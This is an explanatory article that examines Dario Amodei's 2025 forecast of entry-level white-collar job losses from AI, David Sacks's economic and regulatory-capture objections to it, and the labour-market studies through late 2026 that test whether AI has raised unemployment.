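# David Sacks and Dario Amodei on AI Job Losses

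## What did Amodei predict, and why did Sacks think it would not happen?

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that the forecast was wrong and that such warnings served a campaign for regulation. At the time, Congress was considering a proposal to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

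Sacks came to the job from venture capital and, before that, PayPal. President-elect Trump picked him in December 2024 (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*). He left the post on 26 March 2026, telling Bloomberg Television, according to Reuters, that he had reached the end of his time as a "special government employee", a temporary rank limited to 130 days' service a year. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to Sacks, accuses him of stretching that limit. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of business people and academics. He seems to have kept his influence since leaving the post. In September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI, and quoted him on public fears of the technology: "I think this is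 becoming a panic."

### The forecast

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, published on 28 May 2025, Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. That means between May 2026 and May 2030.

An entry-level white-collar job is an office or professional job that normally goes to someone starting a career, such as a junior analyst, a paralegal or a junior programmer. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. It leaves out anyone who has stopped looking, which matters for a forecast about young people who may never get a first job. The forecast is worded as something that "could" happen, and the column gives no probability, so if nothing of the kind has happened by 2030, that would count against Amodei but not strictly refute him.

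The column also describes how he and others in the industry feared it would happen. AI companies keep improving their models until they match people on more and more tasks, while government says little and most workers take no notice. At the time, Anthropic's own data showed people using AI mainly for augmentation, where the AI helps a worker do a task. Amodei expected companies to shift towards automation, where the AI does the task in the worker's place, in "as little as a couple of years or less". Then, almost overnight, managers see the savings. They stop opening new positions, stop filling vacant ones, and then replace existing staff with agents, which are AI systems that complete whole pieces of work on their own.

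The first two of those steps involve no layoffs. Displacement occurs when firms cut jobs or leave openings unfilled because AI does the work. It can go on for some time without anyone being fired, and it first affects people applying for their first job. Axios did cite layoffs at Microsoft (6,000 people), Walmart (1,500) and CrowdStrike (500) as early signs, but its column includes a statement mentioning AI only for CrowdStrike. Such lists may reflect AI washing, which is blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes.

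Amodei's first remedy was the warning itself, and his second was publishing data on how people use AI at work. Anthropic had created an Economic Index, which tracks how people in different occupations use Claude, and he hoped other companies would publish similar data. Researchers use such data to estimate AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. A high exposure score does not mean that jobs are disappearing. The column's other remedies were teaching workers to use AI alongside their own skills, briefing Congress, and retraining.

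The most concrete proposal was a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each paid use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. Amodei said this was not in his economic interest. Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as he expected. That estimate looks high. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the firms that build on them together earning about $3 trillion a year. Three per cent of that is $90 billion, so the tax would take about 11 years to raise its first trillion.

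### How many people would that be?

US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise to 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work, and a rise to 20% would put roughly 27 million more out of work. The $90 billion from the token tax would give each of those 27 million people about $3,300 a year.

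If AI removed half of entry-level office jobs, and nobody who lost one found other work or stopped looking, that loss alone would raise unemployment by half of those jobs' share of the labour force. Starting from 4.2%, unemployment would reach 10% if the share were 11.6%, or more than one worker in nine, and 20% if it were 31.6%, or nearly one in three.

Halving entry-level office jobs could not by itself raise unemployment to 20%, the top of Amodei's range. If a career lasts forty years and its entry-level stage lasts five, about one worker in eight is a beginner. Even if every beginner worked in an office and none of those who lost their jobs found other work, halving their jobs would only just bring the unemployment rate to 10%. Reaching the upper part of the range would require further losses among experienced staff, outside offices, or from a slump as people without wages stop spending.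 The column does describe losses beyond junior posts, with mass elimination of jobs across technology, finance, law and consulting, "especially entry-level gigs".

Amodei's forecast contains two predictions, one about junior office jobs and one about unemployment, and either could be wrong without the other. Anyone assessing the forecast in 2030 will have to check them separately. Firms might halve their junior posts while the people who would have filled them find work in hospitals, building or sales. The unemployment rate, which has stayed low so far, would then hardly move. Or a recession unrelated to AI might raise unemployment to 10% without hitting junior office jobs harder than others.

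### Sacks's economic case

Sacks argued that AI could replace parts of a job more easily than the whole job. "I think it's actually very hard to replace a human job entirely," he said at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington in June 2025, according to Quartz. He expected agents to work under the guidance of people who knew how to use them, and he thought a worker's real competitor would be a colleague who was better with AI. He did not expect a "giant wave of unemployment", and he pointed to earlier technological revolutions. Farming, for example, came to need far fewer people, and those it no longer needed found other work.

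Sacks gave his technical reasons two months later in a long post on X, described in detail in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025). He argued that models need context and heavy prompting, and that someone has to verify the output and repeat the process several times before it has any value to a business. Models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. He borrowed the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's description of AI as a "middle-to-middle" technology, meaning that people have to start and finish the work. He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as people in every area).

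Some of the best support for the claim about tasks comes from Amodei's own company. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that no job in the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations has all of its tasks handled by Claude, and that complex work still needs people to direct Claude and catch its errors. Lichtenberg noted that this is hard to reconcile with Amodei's warnings.

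But jobs can still be lost even if AI doesn't entirely replace any one worker. If AI does half the work of each of a firm's ten junior analysts, the firm needs only five of them, unless it finds twice as much analysis worth doing. The line about losing your job to someone who uses AI better has the same problem. If one analyst with AI can do the work of three, the other two still lose their jobs. Sacks's argument also requires demand for the work to grow about as fast as AI makes each worker more productive. His growth optimism suggests that he believes it will, but the slogan doesn't establish that.

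Sacks's point about prompting and checking fairly described the models of August 2025, but such descriptions go out of date quickly. By January 2026 Amodei could cite an assessment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours' worth of human work with 50% reliability. That figure supports Amodei because such a model can do far more than one that needs prompting at every step, but it also supports Sacks because a model that fails half the time needs someone to check its work. By June 2026, Amodei wrote, models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

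### Would it take 10% growth?

*All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, discussed the forecast on 31 May 2025, three days after the Axios column. The discussion changed it to a claim that half of all white-collar jobs would disappear within two years, omitting "entry-level" and shortening the maximum time from five years to two. One argument made in the discussion, that job losses on such a scale would require the economy to grow at 10% a year, deserves a proper test.

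Amodei had himself predicted an economic boom alongside the unemployment, so this point does not contradict him. In the scenario he described to Axios, cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and the budget is balanced, but 20% of people are out of work.

The economic argument is partly right. Employment grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the growth of output per worker. Suppose the labour force stays the same size and unemployment rises from 4.2% to 20%. The number of people at work then falls by about a sixth. If the economy does not grow, each remaining worker has to produce 20% more, which over five years is 3.7% a year. Mass job loss is therefore possible without economic growth, but output per worker must rise quickly and firms must use the gain to cut costs instead of producing more. Over two years, the required rise is more than 9% a year, so the podcast's shortened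 window made the forecast look much less plausible than the original.

Sacks also estimated growth, telling the Washington conference that he could see AI driving it to "something like 4 or 5%". The table shows what several combinations would require over five years, assuming a constant labour force and using 4.5% for Sacks's range.

| Growth of the economy, per year | Unemployment after five years | Required growth in output per worker, per year |
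|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.7% |
| 4.5% (Sacks) | 4.2%, unchanged | 4.5% |
| 4.5% (Sacks) | 10% | 5.8% |
| 4.5% (Sacks) | 20% | 8.3% |
| 10% (Amodei) | 20% | 14.0% |

The sceptics have a point about the last row. Amodei's full scenario has output per worker nearly doubling in five years, and no rich country has sustained a rate like that. The middle rows weaken Sacks's case. The boom he forecasts would come with full employment if output per worker grew by 4.5% a year, but with 10% unemployment if it grew by 5.8%. Because those rates differ by little more than one percentage point, his forecast cannot rule out the low end of Amodei's range. The two men disagree about how fast AI can plausibly raise output per worker, and whether firms will respond by producing more or by employing fewer people.

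### What Amodei has said since

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei restated the prediction with a softer verb. He wrote that AI could "displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. A few pages later he described the jobs as being "disrupted", which is weaker still, since a job can be disrupted and survive. He left out the unemployment figure. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and complained that some critics had overlooked the time range and thought he was saying it already was.

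Most of the essay's economic section reads as a reply to the argument from history. Amodei accepts the farming example. In his account, better ploughs first made farmers more productive. Then threshing machines took over parts of the job, and people did more of what was left. When machines do 90% of the work, a person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Finally, machines did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed. The share of Americans living on farms fell from 90% two and a half centuries ago to the low single digits today. The workers moved to factories and later to offices, and full employment returned.

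Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat. AI, he argues, is improving much faster than farm machinery did and affects a broader range of work. Someone who couldn't get a job in finance could once have tried consulting or law, which call for similar abilities, but AI is reaching all three fields together. It will also be good at many of the new jobs that would normally go to displaced workers. He worries too that AI is displacing weaker performers first and then stronger ones, so the people who lose their jobs will share a lower general ability, which retraining does little to change. Finally, he disputes Sacks's claim about pieces of jobs. People usually keep their jobs alongside a machine by doing what it can't, but AI companies look for those gaps and train the next model to fill them.

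Amodei's point about breadth seems the strongest, because the farming precedent is reassuring only if displaced workers have other work to move into. Speed alone, as he concedes, makes the transition more painful but not permanent. The claim about gaps is an extrapolation from the many that companies have closed within months, but the supervision that McCrory described was still necessary in July 2026. Amodei says his window runs to five years to allow for slow adoption, though he expects AI to be capable of most or all jobs well before that.

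In May 2026 he sounded like a different man. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, everyone does the other 10%, and that part "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", with about ten times the productivity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, took this as a change of narrative. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, went further and had both men admitting that they were wrong. Altman, the head of OpenAI, did say that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. The words that Rogelberg quotes from Amodei contain no such admission, and the article gives his original forecast as 50% of white-collar jobs, without "entry-level", the same slip that the podcast made a year earlier. (The figure of one in five white-collar jobs in four years, from the headline of Jassem (2026),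 in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, belongs to a report on scenarios that Anthropic outlined later, and shouldn't be read as a revision of the May 2025 number.)

Taken alone, the May remark matches Sacks's position almost word for word. Read with the January essay, it describes the middle stage of the farming story, before the collapse. Even in that stage, if each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds up only if customers want ten times as much. If demand only triples, seven in ten jobs disappear. Economists call the hopeful case Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines made coal cheaper to use and so increased coal consumption. Whether demand for legal research or financial modelling would grow as it did for coal is an empirical question that the remark doesn't address.

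A month later, Amodei was pessimistic again. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". He also listed more remedies than he had in the Axios interview, including wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job; tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs; and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support such as a universal basic income.

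Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework alongside the essay, with policies for three levels of disruption: unemployment of about 5%, about 10% (which it calls "recession-level"), and a level beyond that. Amodei's original 10–20% range falls within the upper two levels, though the company declines to predict which level will occur. At the second level, it would support government rules to manage the pace of displacement, provided that they bind every firm equally. In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei returned to the mechanism he had relied on in May, writing that the pace of AI may overwhelm the usual ways labour markets adapt, including Jevons' paradox.

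## Was the warning part of a campaign for regulation?

Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company it should restrain. It doesn't require bribery, because following a rule can cost a small company about as much as a large one, which hurts the small one more. A safety rule that costs $10 million a year would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million, but only about 0.14% of Anthropic's revenue at its October 2025 pace of $7 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, explains Sacks's version of the charge, which is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that those rules eliminate start-ups and open-source rivals. If Sacks is right, the rules Anthropic has asked for should be costly and apply to smaller competitors.

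### From the moratorium to the October accusation

In the spring of 2025, the White House was backing a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, part of the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The administration argued that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle*. Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against it, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, published by the news site Semafor on 30 May, two days after Amodei's forecast appeared. White House staff had come to see the company as an obstacle. They complained about its lobbying and its hiring of former Biden officials. The jobs forecast also annoyed them, though it was apparently not their main grievance.

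The next day, the hosts of Sacks's podcast *All-In* suggested that Anthropic's warnings coincided with key moments in its fundraising. At about the same time, Barack Obama shared a *New York Times* article on AI and job losses that reported Amodei's forecast, and he called for public discussion of how to gain AI's benefits and limit its harms. Sacks wrote on X that when Obama shared "hyperbolic and unproven claims about AI job loss", it was "part of an influence operation". He said the goal was "Global AI Governance", which he called a power grab by bureaucrats and international institutions. He also said the organisers were billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. Some effective altruists prioritise preventing catastrophes, including ones caused by AI.

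In early June, Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt" and asked instead for a national framework requiring leading firms to disclose their safety policies, Semafor reported. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Anthropic's lobbying can hardly have decided such a lopsided vote, and Albergotti had predicted that it wouldn't make much difference. In September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and the bill became law later that month.

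Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October, in response to an essay rather than the jobs forecast. On 13 October Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy head, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" and argued that too many people were pretending it could not threaten humanity. Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". A couple of days later he added that Anthropic had positioned itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

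Amodei answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which didn't mention jobs. He listed what Anthropic and the administration agreed on, including a $200 million defence contract and the president's AI Action Plan. He wrote that Anthropic had opposed only one provision of the budget bill, and that it preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws but could not wait for Congress.

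### What supports the charge

Anthropic did seek regulation, and it helped shape the law that passed. Amodei says the company proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller firms. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other leading developers already followed. This is probably the best evidence for Sacks's view, because such a law requires little change from a company that already complies, while binding any rival that would rather not. Anthropic also gave a competitive reason for the law, saying that without it developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. A company would want to prevent that whether it cared only about safety or only about its market share.

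The hiring is weaker evidence. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra from the Biden administration, and a third former official, Ben Buchanan, advised it. Buchanan had helped design Biden's limits on AI chip exports, and he opposed the Trump administration's plan to sell such chips to Gulf states. But Albergotti also names two Anthropic policy staff who had worked for Republicans. The company clearly wanted influence in Washington, as do all its large competitors.

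There are also financial links to effective altruism. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes how Sacks widened his accusation in November 2025 to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calculates that a few donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI (the risk that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future). She identifies Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest donor. It has funded safety research at OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt's map contains hundreds of separate organisations, and a shared donor doesn't prove that they coordinate.

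Did that money make people afraid for their jobs? Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, while the billionaires talk about other things. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had objected in June 2025 that Sacks and his co-hosts conflated the fear of unemployment with the fear of human extinction. They used "doomer" for people with either fear, though these are mostly different groups. Mowshowitz called job loss "a mundane problem, calling for mundane solutions". He thought Amodei's forecast was too aggressive but was confident that Amodei believed it.

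His objection weakens the Obama post, in which Sacks treated a newspaper article about job losses as a step towards world government of AI. But it doesn't entirely clear Amodei, who warns of both dangers himself, sometimes in the same essay. Someone afraid of losing a job may well become more willing to support AI laws of every kind.

Anthropic also gains if people believe what Amodei says about its product. A forecast that AI will soon do half of junior office work gives employers a reason to buy the product and investors a reason to pay more for the company's shares. Any head of an AI company who makes such a forecast is also advertising, even if the forecast is sincere.

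### What counts against it

SB 53 is a poor way to hold back small rivals. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on their risk assessments before releasing powerful new models. It also protects whistleblowers and provides for fines. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) that the framework and risk-assessment duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, counting affiliates. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates as businesses under common control, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

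However, Amodei overstated the exemption when he wrote that the law exempted any company below $500 million in revenue and applied only to the very largest. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), points out that every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

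That still leaves out nearly all start-ups. The law covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $140 million. A start-up that builds its product on someone else's model doesn't pay for such a run and doesn't have to report. The firms below the revenue threshold that still have to report are well-funded laboratories that have yet to sell much. They mainly have to provide a page of product information, and must also report to the state if something goes seriously wrong.

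Anthropic had also passed up the chance to back a tougher bill, California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Mowshowitz says Anthropic asked for major softening of the bill, got it, and still declined to endorse it. A company trying to burden its rivals with compliance costs should have wanted the strict version. The timing also undercuts Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the rush of state laws. Albergotti counts 600 AI bills across the country in 2024, 100 of which became law, and Anthropic didn't endorse SB 53 until the following year.

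The jobs forecast fits the alleged scheme even less well. SB 53 concerns mass casualties and very large financial damage, not employment. The remedies Amodei proposed with the forecast included a tax on the revenue of companies like Anthropic, under which companies with higher sales would pay more. None of the remedies would have given Anthropic an advantage over a smaller competitor.

Amodei argued in his defence that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. This is convincing for start-ups that build on Claude, but it hardly applies to those that compete with it, which are the ones a captured regulator would harm.

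Anthropic also risked a good deal by angering the government. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* notes that AI companies out of favour with the administration could lose lucrative contracts and influence over policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026. That dispute was over the company's limits on military use of its models, not jobs, but it showed how serious a conflict with the government could become. Albergotti had suggested a commercial reason for taking the risk: a reputation for principle might attract researchers, and there would eventually be another president. By October, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), he had concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

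On this evidence, Anthropic wanted rules that suited it, as companies generally do. But the rules it obtained barely affect smaller rivals, so they don't fit the term "regulatory capture" well.

### Raising money and selling shares

It is hard to test whether Anthropic timed its warnings to its fundraising. Amodei gave the May 2025 forecast shortly after the company completed a funding round, rather than before. But investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion then and at $965 billion a year later. A company growing that fast is rarely far from its next round, so almost anything its chief executive says will fall close to one.

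In May 2026, Amodei drew suspicion for softening his warning. He had begun to say that automation might expand people's work, and the headline of Rogelberg's article described him and Sam Altman as "walking back" their predictions "as they eye blockbuster IPOs" (first sales of shares to the public). The article reports that both men's companies were preparing to sell shares, but it gives no evidence that this caused either man to change his tone.

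Amodei's later statements make it less likely that he had softened his forecast to reassure future shareholders. In June he again warned of significant and lasting job loss. In September he said of AI development in general, "We need to slow down", in the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The share sale was still ahead both times, so he would have had the same reason to reassure them. In August, Kahn reported that the sale might come as soon as the autumn.

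The two suspicions also undermine each other, because the first requires alarming forecasts to attract investors and the second requires reassuring ones to do so. Both may be true if venture capitalists like bold claims and public shareholders prefer calm, but someone has to show that and also explain the June warning. Otherwise, any statement Amodei makes about jobs will count as proof that he is after money.

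### Sacks's interests

Sacks has interests of his own, since his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, makes its money from the growth of young technology companies. He says that state laws are damaging "the startup ecosystem", the business that made him rich. A ten-year halt to most state AI laws would have spared startups the cost of complying with those laws. Axios asked whether it was hypocritical of him to accuse anyone of regulatory capture, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles.

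Sacks's policy suits his industry, and he had a government office from which to pursue it. That would be damning by the standard he applies to Anthropic, but by a fairer standard it shows only that he had something to gain. He may believe that light regulation is best for the country, just as Amodei may believe that disclosure laws are. But Sacks was advising the president from inside the government, while Amodei had to lobby it, so Sacks's interests called for at least as much scrutiny.

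### What a motive could prove

Amodei's forecast is about what employers will do by 2030, and their decisions don't depend on why he made it. If someone found a memo in which he admitted to making it purely to get AI regulated, that would be a scandal, but junior analysts' jobs would be no safer.

A motive does affect how much Amodei's warning counts as evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a statement should raise someone's confidence in a claim only if the speaker would be more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. If Amodei would have issued the same warning either way, a person who gave the forecast a 20% chance before hearing it from him should still give it 20% afterwards. His motive would count against the forecast only if he were more likely to give such warnings when the job losses were not coming than when they were,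 and nobody in this dispute has offered a reason to think that.

So if Sacks were proved right about Amodei's motives, Amodei's testimony would no longer count as evidence, but everything else would, including the employment figures. Likewise, Sacks's investments cannot make his economic arguments wrong. There is also some reason to listen to people with a stake in the answer. Amodei has one because he runs an AI company, but for the same reason he sees new models before almost anyone else.

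### August and September 2026

By the summer of 2026, the argument had moved to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models compete directly with companies that sell access to their own, so a ban would be a much clearer case of regulatory capture than SB 53. In July, after a Chinese open-weight model came close to matching the best American models, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

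In August, Sacks repeated the accusation of regulatory capture on his podcast, and Amodei defended himself at length on X. He wrote that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval, while China's developers would not. Kahn quotes him as saying that Amodei thought the most advanced AI was too powerful to spread widely, while his own side thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

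Kahn took Amodei's side, arguing that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow food-safety rules. He conceded that large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison works well for disclosure laws but less well for laws that require approval before release, because a restaurant doesn't need a permit for each new dish.

Sacks also suspected that mild rules would lead to strict ones. Later in August, he called voluntary standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", quoted in Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and its rules bind all of them.

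In September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and asked the government for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could discuss how. Sacks told them to slow down without one. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that if they didn't want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the easiest way was to "agree not to build it". He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, under which people harmed by a faulty product can sue its maker. He also told CBS News that it was up to developers to make their products safe. He still thought the alarm was politically motivated. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he suggested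 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the latest calls for reform, was "orchestrated".

The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible here than it was in 2025. Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, whatever their reasons. A slowdown by the leading companies alone would help smaller rivals catch up, but an approval process could stop them from doing so.

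The two men had moved closer on disclosure, though. Sacks told Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Amodei had asked for a national disclosure standard in June 2025. Neither disclosure nor product liability would do much for displaced workers, who can't sue over being replaced by a model that does their job well.

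## Has AI raised unemployment or cut jobs across the economy?

So far AI has had no clear effect on national unemployment. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from the 4.6% first reported for November 2025. But the national rate alone can't show AI's effect, because interest rates, tariffs and retirements also change it. AI could be destroying jobs while something else creates them, so researchers compare occupations.

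Most of them start from O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks that make up some 800 occupations. They score each task by how much of it AI could do or speed up. On a scale that Anthropic's economists borrowed from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. They combine the scores into an exposure rating for each occupation, then check whether employment, pay or unemployment has changed differently in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

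If unemployment rises by 2 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 1.5 points among the least exposed, AI might explain the extra half point. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, cancels out the effect of a slump that hits everyone equally. But it also cancels out any harm from AI that spreads evenly, for instance if laid-off analysts take shop jobs that other people would have got.

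### The study behind the "hoax" post

In December 2025, Sacks posted figures on X under the words "AI Job Loss Hoax Exposed". They came from the investment company Vanguard, according to Benzinga's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Debunks AI-Linked Job Losses* (2025). Jobs had grown by 1.7% in occupations with high AI exposure and by 0.8% in all others. Real wages (wages after inflation) had grown by 3.8% in the high-exposure occupations and by 0.7% in the others. "Rather than causing job loss, AI is making workers more productive," Sacks wrote, and he credited it with the gains in both jobs and wages.

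Sacks copied the numbers correctly from Vanguard's (2025) economic outlook for investors. They are annual rates, which Benzinga's account doesn't mention, so over the two years of the study employment grew by about 3.4% in exposed occupations and about 1.6% in the others. Vanguard also gives pre-pandemic rates, which make the comparison stronger than the one Sacks posted.

| Growth per year | 2015–2019 | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Change in percentage points |
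|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, high exposure | 1.0% | 1.7% | +0.7 |
| Jobs, all others | 1.1% | 0.8% | −0.3 |
| Real wages, high exposure | 0.1% | 3.8% | +3.7 |
| Real wages, all others | 0.5% | 0.7% | +0.2 |

Relative to the rest, exposed occupations gained a point a year in job growth and 3.5 points in wage growth. According to KEYT, Vanguard's economist left out 2020–2022 because the pandemic job market was too unusual to serve as a baseline. That seems reasonable. The exposed occupations are those where current AI could automate the largest share of working hours under moderate supervision. Vanguard counts about 100 of them in its text but about 140 in the note to its chart.

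None of this evidence shows that there was a hoax. The comparison can't establish that AI caused the gains, because demand for exposed occupations may have grown for other reasons. Vanguard was more careful than Sacks. It wrote only that the pattern "suggests" AI was making workers more productive, and it accepted that some occupations had lost jobs to automation.

The wage figures are especially hard to interpret. If an occupation has 80 senior workers on $100,000 and 20 juniors on $50,000, cutting half of the juniors raises average pay by almost 5%, although nobody has had a raise. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite result on pay. It used records of what people do with Claude instead of estimates of what AI could do. Across 321 occupations, it found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly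 exposed ones after 2023, with the largest losses among the lowest paid. Like Vanguard, it found no sign of falling employment.

Averages can also hide job losses among beginners. If workers aged 22–25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation and their number falls by 16%, the occupation loses only 1.3% of its jobs, and hiring a few more older workers makes up for it. Vanguard's data also stop in June 2025, a month after Amodei made his forecast and almost a year before the period the forecast covers. They are good evidence that AI wasn't causing mass job losses by then, but Amodei had not claimed that it was.

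### Other ways of looking

In October 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution instead tested whether the share of Americans working in AI-exposed jobs was shrinking, as it would if AI were automating jobs at scale. The shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The unemployed did not increasingly come from exposed occupations either.

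They also compared the period with the early years of computers and the internet. The mix of occupations had changed only marginally faster since ChatGPT's release than in those periods, and the speedup began before ChatGPT existed. The comparison doesn't rule out large changes later, since computers did eventually transform office work. But that took decades, and Amodei predicts job losses within five years.

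The Yale and Brookings researchers say their method could miss small effects on jobs but would detect very large ones. Later updates haven't changed the result. In April 2026 the Budget Lab still described a picture that "largely reflects stability", according to Fortune (2026). Its analysis of 14 October found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

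*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), divides workers into fifths by their exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. This also looks more like a generally weaker job market than like AI replacing people.

Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. Their measure of AI exposure counts only tasks people already use Claude for at work and gives automation twice the weight of augmentation. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no measured exposure, and couldn't distinguish the difference in unemployment from zero.

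The economists estimate that their method can detect differences in unemployment of about one percentage point. The exposed quarter of the US labour force is nearly 43 million people, so AI could have put some 400,000 of them out of work without the economists being able to tell. Much larger losses would be obvious. Anthropic calculates that if employers laid off the most exposed tenth of all workers, unemployment would jump from 3% to 43% in the exposed quarter and from 4% to 13% nationally. Even a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", which would double the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%, should be visible.

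One recent result conflicts with these. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing jobs any faster.

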